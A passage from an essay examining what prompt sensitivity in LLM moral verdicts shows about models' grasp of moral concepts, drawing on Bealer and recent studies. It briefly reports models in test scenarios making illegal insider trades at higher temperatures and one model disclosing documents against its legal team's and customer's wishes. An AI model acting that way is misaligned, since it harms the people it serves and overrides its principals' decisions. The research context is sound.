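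People and models also respond to changes that might matter morally. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, most of which are out of date. The researchers varied the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the suffering more vividly or making the victims members of the agent's family. They averaged over several question formats and both orders of the options so that neither would distort the results.

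Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the shifts were 8 points for benefits, 11 for suffering and 12 for family. These shifts are similar in size to the models', but most models responded most strongly to benefits, while people responded most strongly to family. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as they did.

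### Yes-no bias in newer models

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models, the newest in any of these studies, on 20 established moral dilemmas, running 1.35 million trials in all. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5; GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna; and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A model may answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" because it favours the act, tends to produce the word "yes", or tends to pick the option printed first. Huang separated these explanations by asking both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", reversing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

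With reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to favour an act when doing so required the answer "yes" than when it required "no". About 70 of those points came from the word and 21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost free of bias, with a difference of only 8 points on the same test. But with neutral labels, it tended to affirm whatever the question asked, whether the question was about approving or opposing the act. Luna was 42 points more likely to favour an act when that was the affirmative answer. An ordinary test that only reverses the question would have missed this bias, Luna's largest, and ranked it among the best models.

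Reasoning reduced bias more in some models than in others. It removed most of Sonnet 4.5's bias, and Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 42 points to 22. Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned as much as possible. But models did not always reason when asked to. At its low reasoning setting, Sonnet 5 went straight to the answer 99% of the time.

The biases were largest where a model leaned only slightly towards one side, and disappeared where it leaned strongly. Similarly, verdicts on the Reddit posts changed most in ambiguous cases. A test made up of easy cases could therefore make a biased model look stable.

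Huang also found that when the models rated each course of action on numerical scales, their ratings changed much less across different wordings and scales than their yes-or-no answers had. The models also stated their decisions in their own words, and two other models classified these statements, agreeing with each other 99.3% of the time. The decisions closely matched the ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Free text had produced very different verdicts on the Reddit posts, but there the models were not asked to decide anything, whereas Huang told them to choose between two courses of action.

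None of these studies tested the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered at the end of 2026. Those models may do better, but being newer is not much evidence of that, because Huang found that neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its pattern of biases.

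## What prompt sensitivity shows about a model's grasp of moral concepts

It is tempting to conclude from these shifts that language models understand moral concepts only in part:

1. Anyone who fully understood wrongness would give the same verdict on a case when only irrelevant details of the prompt changed.
2. Models' verdicts often change when only irrelevant details change.
3. Therefore, models do not fully understand wrongness.

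*Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Daniel Kilov and colleagues, describes an earlier study in which models got "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. Rewording cases without changing their moral content could also flip the models' verdicts. Kilov and colleagues take this to reveal "reliance on linguistic patterns rather than moral understanding".

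The argument is valid, and premise 2 is true of many models. Premise 1 is the weak point, at least if full understanding means what Bealer calls determinate possession.

### What one flip shows

Determinate possession depends on what a thinker could settle with better thinking and more concepts, so it does not require her to judge correctly now. Bealer criticizes Christopher Peacocke and James Higginbotham for holding that anyone who understands a concept already implicitly knows every knowable necessary truth involving it. He considers this far too strong, because a woman who has never experienced grey can fully understand "chromic" without yet knowing whether grey is chromic.

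Bealer also discusses a person whose answers conflict. Suppose it seems to the woman with the journal that no triangle could be a multigon, but when she sees a triangle, she believes that it is a multigon. Bealer says that her cognitive conditions are clearly abnormal, and he does not infer that she misunderstands the concept. We could say the same of a model that calls an act wrong under one wording and permissible under another. The conflicting answers show that the model has not settled the case in its present conditions, but they don't show whether it could do so in better ones.

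To repair the argument, a critic would have to show that the verdicts keep changing however much the conditions improve. No experiment can try every improvement, though a clear trend would be some evidence. What counts as improving a model's conditions is also unclear. Giving the model more time to reason is close to what Bealer has in mind. Further training fits less clearly, because he requires the thinker to understand the proposition in the same way throughout, and training might make verdicts steadier by changing how the model understands it. So greater stability in a company's next model is weak evidence about how well the old one understood wrongness.

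### From verdicts on cases to theories

Bealer's completeness clause covers property-identities, not every verdict on a case. He counts "good" as semantically stable, and "wrong" is presumably stable too, so the clause applies in its strong form. Anyone who fully understands a true property-identity about wrongness could then, in principle, work out that it is true.

The footbridge case could refute the claim that being wrong is the same property as failing to bring about the best consequences, if pushing the man would have the best consequences and still be wrong. A model whose verdict on the push keeps changing cannot use this case, but it could still reject the claim because of another, such as a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. The push could then remain unsettled without casting doubt on the model's understanding. On Bealer's definition, instability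 casts doubt on that understanding when it affects so many cases that the model cannot reach a settled theory.

Two results would be much more damaging than a single flip. In the first, a model reasons for as long as it can, considers every case that might help and builds a theory of wrongness, but its theory still depends on how a researcher worded the first case. The model then never settles whether being wrong is failing to bring about the best consequences, because a settled answer has to come out the same on every attempt. A thinker with full understanding could settle this, since either the claim or its denial is a true property-identity. In the second, no improvement would ever remove the dependence on wording, which would mean that the model lacks full understanding.

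Suppose two models reach settled answers to the same question that contradict each other. By Bealer's correctness clause, the settled answers of anyone who fully understands a question are true, so at least one of the models does not fully understand the question.

The experiments on prompt sensitivity are far from establishing either result, because they compare single answers without having models build and revise a theory. Even a successful argument might show less than it seems to, since Bealer allows that determinate possession may come in degrees. A model could understand wrongness incompletely but well enough for most purposes.

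### Whether models have intuitions or beliefs

All of this assumes that a model has the mental states that Bealer's definition requires. He takes intuitions to be conscious seemings, and even nominal possession of a concept requires real attitudes, such as beliefs, whose content includes that concept.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants language models functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not human-like understanding, unified beliefs or conscious experience. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model that prints "This is wrong" has not stated anything, so it does not contradict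 itself by printing the opposite later.

Other philosophers are more willing to credit models with attitudes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of the main theories of what makes an internal state represent something. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of accounts of belief and desire, language agents can have both. These agents combine a language model with records of plans and memories in ordinary language. The paper concedes that psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by the roles that scientific psychology finds for them, may disagree because the internal workings of these systems differ so much from ours.

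Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour as a whole, whether or not it is conscious. On this view, if a model's verdict on the switch case flips with the answer labels, we have little reason to attribute either belief about the switch to it. It could still possess the concept of wrongness nominally because of other, steadier beliefs, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong. But Bealer rules out determinate possession for anyone who has a concept "just by virtue of satisfying our attribution practices", so a defender of models who relies only on what it makes sense to attribute can establish at most nominal possession.

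In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers credits models with quasi-beliefs, which we can attribute on the basis of behaviour without deciding whether they are real beliefs. He also argues that when we talk to a model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. If so, a researcher who compares verdicts from two conversations is comparing two entities, and different verdicts do not show that either entity was inconsistent. But both conversations use the same trained network, so a regular pattern of differences is still evidence about how that network responds to wording.

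If models have no conscious seemings, they have no intuitions from which to build a theory, and it is hard to see how they could possess any concept determinately. The conclusion of the tempting argument, that models lack full understanding, would then be true. But prompt sensitivity would not be the reason, because a perfectly consistent model would lack full understanding too.

Flips would still affect whether people should rely on the verdicts. Bealer mentions that calculator readings can be evidence in arithmetic, although they are a less basic source than intuition. People can use these readings without thinking that the calculator understands addition, as long as they have some independent reason to believe it is reliable. They would lose that reason if its sums changed with the font on the display. A model's moral verdicts could be evidence in the same way, but we have far fewer independent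 ways to check them.

### Five explanations of a flip

A model's verdict can vary for any of the five reasons that a person's can.

For a model, sampling noise is the nearest thing to poor conditions for judging. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) varied the "temperature", a setting that makes a model pick less probable words more often when it is raised, in a scenario where an AI agent can trade illegally on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. The model and the prompt were the same, so it would be odd to say that the model understood the wrongness of insider trading at one setting and not at the other. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature, which suggests that noise affects a model's choice most when the model has no strong tendency either way.

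Rewording a dilemma may also change the question being asked. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the verdicts on 37.9% of the dilemmas stayed the same after surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. People telling their own story have an interest in how it sounds, and a sensible reader allows for that. When "I" becomes "the main person", the same sentences read like a neutral observer's report. If a model changes its verdict because it treats the second version as more reliable, it may have a good reason for the change.

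The idea that different prompts call up different concepts is a less convincing explanation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several normative perspectives that may be incompatible, so a prompt that asks for a forum verdict might bring in different standards from one that asks for advice. But a model can apply different standards without using different concepts, just as an actor who plays a utilitarian one night and a Kantian the next can mean the same thing by "wrong" on both nights. Wasson and colleagues also found little sign that models switch between several consistent rankings of moral principles.

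The best evidence of a defective grasp comes from cases in which the moral features are harder to spot. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues. In the first, which used ethical vignettes from published datasets, models generally did better than non-experts, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of five dimensions. The second used new scenarios that placed the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words, and several models did significantly worse than people. If a model identifies a betrayal only when the story uses that word, its grasp of betrayal is at best partial.

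In contrast to earlier work, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models can identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations as well as human experts or better. Even some smaller models did well when the researchers improved how they elicited answers, so some earlier failures may have resulted from how researchers asked the questions.

Research on the inner workings of models suggests that a model may grasp a concept well but not always use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that models form internal features that track one thing across many descriptions. It also finds that shallower heuristics persist alongside these features. If the same is true of wrongness, a change of wording may sometimes flip a model's judgment by letting a heuristic determine the answer, which would be closer to a lapse than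 to a misunderstanding of the concept.

Finally, the output may express no judgment about the case, as when a model tends to print "no" or to choose whichever option comes first. The model's explanation is little help in detecting this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that explanations changed along with the verdicts, and they regard these explanations as rationalizations rather than a stable view of the model's reasoning.

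### The parity argument

People's verdicts are unstable too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of cases had large effects on philosophers' verdicts, and that order affected even specialists in ethics. If this kind of instability proves that a model doesn't fully understand a moral concept, it proves that these specialists don't either.

Hardly anyone would accept that. It is more natural to say that the professors understand wrongness but sometimes judge badly, and a defender of models can say the same about models. Rejecting that defense without a further reason would be what Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this bias includes holding models to standards that humans would not meet either.

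A critic could instead accept that ethicists lack full understanding too. Bealer's theory allows this, because it requires only that *some* possible thinker possess concepts like goodness determinately. But the critic would then struggle to defend the method of cases, which relies on actual people coming reasonably close to full understanding. Philosophers who use their own unstable verdicts as evidence about wrongness have little basis for citing instability as proof that a model lacks the concept.

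The parity argument blocks one way of showing that models lack full understanding, but it gives no reason to think that they have it. We have plenty of other evidence that people understand moral concepts. They learn moral words as children by using them in real quarrels, feel guilty, accept correction, and change what they do when they decide it was wrong. A model's good answers are weaker evidence of understanding because its training text contains many examples of good moral answers. The same amount of instability can therefore undermine the poorly supported belief that a model understands moral concepts without undermining the well-supported belief that a person does.

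### Where models and people differ

Models are also sensitive to things that should hardly affect a careful person, such as the option labels that Oh and Demberg changed, which don't draw attention to any feature of the case. By contrast, people who judge the switch case differently after the footbridge case have at least just thought about something relevant, namely killing one person to save five. Likewise, the words "saved" and "die" draw attention to real features of the disease problem.

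This difference makes the models' answers less trustworthy, but it also makes the flips less informative about their concepts. If a man's hand tends to drift towards the left-hand box on a form, we should not rely on his answers, but we learn nothing from the drift about his views on killing.

The size of these shifts in models can't be compared directly with the size of shifts in surveys of people. Libert and colleagues report that rewording a scenario changed how often one model took an action by as much as 99 percentage points, about twice the largest shifts in the studies of philosophers. In a survey, a 99-point shift would mean that nearly everyone changed their mind. Running one model 100 times is more like asking one person the same question 100 times and erasing their memory in between. If that person firmly says no under one wording and yes under another, the shift is 100 points.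 Surveys contain many such people, but averaging across respondents hides their changes. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people.

Testing conditions also differ, often to the models' disadvantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Andrew Lampinen's point that people in an experiment may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the models they are compared with get only the question. Researchers often discard the answers of people who fail a check, as Bago and colleagues did. A fair comparison would give the models the same chance to show they understood the story, and discard their answers when they did not.

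### Moral performance and moral competence

Good verdicts might come from understanding or from imitation, and Haas and colleagues distinguish the two in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. As UAB Reporter (2026) explains, moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview for the article, "You can perform well but not understand."

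In linguistics, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Linguists use the distinction mainly to excuse errors, since a tired speaker can garble a sentence without forgetting any grammar. Similarly, a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the correct completion. Haas and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which good performance makes researchers overestimate competence. If a model's moral judgment flips when a prompt is reworded, the flip could therefore be a performance error by a competent model or a sign that its good answers were imitation.

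They identify three obstacles to telling which it is:

- The facsimile problem: a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data instead of working through the case. Haas and colleagues therefore want tests with new questions, designed to catch models that guess what the user wants to hear.
- Moral multidimensionality: a verdict should depend on many considerations and ignore others. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party. It makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday.
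- Pluralism: moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so one set of correct answers may not suit every use of a model.

The second point shows why a low flip rate is not enough. A program that answered "wrong" to every question would never flip, but it would condemn the surprise party as firmly as an affair. A competent model changes its verdict when it learns about the party, but not when it learns the day of the week.

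May does not believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also argue that checking for acceptable outputs is not enough, and that evidence of genuine moral understanding is still lacking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that if competence includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, today's models do not have it. Tests of their verdicts are irrelevant to competence in that strong sense.

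The definition Haas and colleagues use is less demanding and does not mention consciousness, so researchers can test for competence without first deciding whether models have intuitions. But someone might be competent with a concept without possessing it determinately. They might respond to all the right considerations in everyday life and still have gaps in their understanding of wrongness that only an unusual case would reveal.

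### Which results would count for or against full understanding

Libert and colleagues come close to testing both parts of competence, stability and sensitivity, in the same models. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (their developers have since released newer ones), three scenarios in which an AI agent must choose whether to act. In one scenario, the agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The researchers raised the upgrade's price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension, and wrote five paraphrases of each version.

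The models mostly responded sensibly to what was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. A model clearly reversed direction as the stakes rose in only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. But for eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed the rate of action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario.

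These shifts provide little evidence about whether the model understands wrongness, because the researchers designed the scenarios so that acting and not acting were both defensible. Someone who thinks two options are permissible can choose either without making a mistake about what is wrong. An operator who wants predictable behaviour still has reason to worry about the shifts.

The clear versions of the scenarios are more informative. In these, everyone affected wanted the same thing and the people in charge explicitly permitted it, so what counts as a clear case does not depend on how often the models agree. In a scenario about whether to tell a customer how a financial company uses personal data, the less stable model handled the clear cases better. GPT-5.4's choices were unstable when the case was unclear, but it chose correctly in every clear case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details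 almost every time when the case was unclear, but was right in only about 72% of the clear cases, where always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. It chose to disclose them even after the legal team had said that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

Libert and colleagues describe two hypotheses that fit their data. The first is that each model has an underlying policy, which the wording of the prompt distorts. The second is that no policy underlies the model's answers, which simply vary with the wording. Only the first is compatible with anything like full understanding.

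Giving models more time to reason could help separate these hypotheses, because reasoning should reduce distortion. So far, it has made some models much steadier but hardly helped in the Reddit study. Ideally, reasoning would make models less sensitive to irrelevant changes while leaving them sensitive to relevant ones. Sauter and Schirmer found that it only slightly changed how models responded to benefits, suffering and family ties. This is a little encouraging, though philosophers dispute whether all of these factors should affect a verdict, and a more vivid description of the same suffering is arguably just another framing.

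Besides examining verdicts, researchers can test whether a model picks out the same moral features of a situation after changes that should not matter morally, as *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) does. This avoids having one model grade another's answers, which would make sense only if we already knew that the grader was good at noticing such features.

The table lists tests that would help to tell the explanations apart:

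| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does rewording flip more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt? | Wording matters, and other tests must show why | The flips are probably sampling noise |
| Do verdicts follow the labels, the order of the options or the word "yes"? | To that extent, the output expresses no judgment about the case | The flips are more likely to concern the case itself |
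| Does the model give the same answers about the facts of both versions? | It is probably answering the same question each time | The rewrite changed the question, so the flip may be reasonable |
| Are verdicts stable within each assigned role but different between roles? | The model applies different standards, or possibly different concepts, in different roles | Roles do not explain the flips |
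| Do flips shrink when the model reasons for longer? | Poor conditions explain them, which is compatible with full understanding | A defective grasp, or no judgment at all, becomes more likely |
| Do flips spare clear cases? | The model may understand the concept and leave hard cases unsettled, as many people do | This is good evidence of a defective grasp or of no judgment, once noise and format are ruled out |
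| Do verdicts change when a morally relevant fact changes? | This supports moral competence | Any stability may come from a rigid habit |
| Does the model find the relevant features in new cases that bury them in detail? | Imitation of familiar examples becomes less likely | The model's grasp is probably partial |
| Do theories of wrongness built from differently worded cases come to agree? | This is some evidence of a priori stability, which full understanding needs | If they still disagree after every improvement researchers can devise, this is strong evidence against full understanding |
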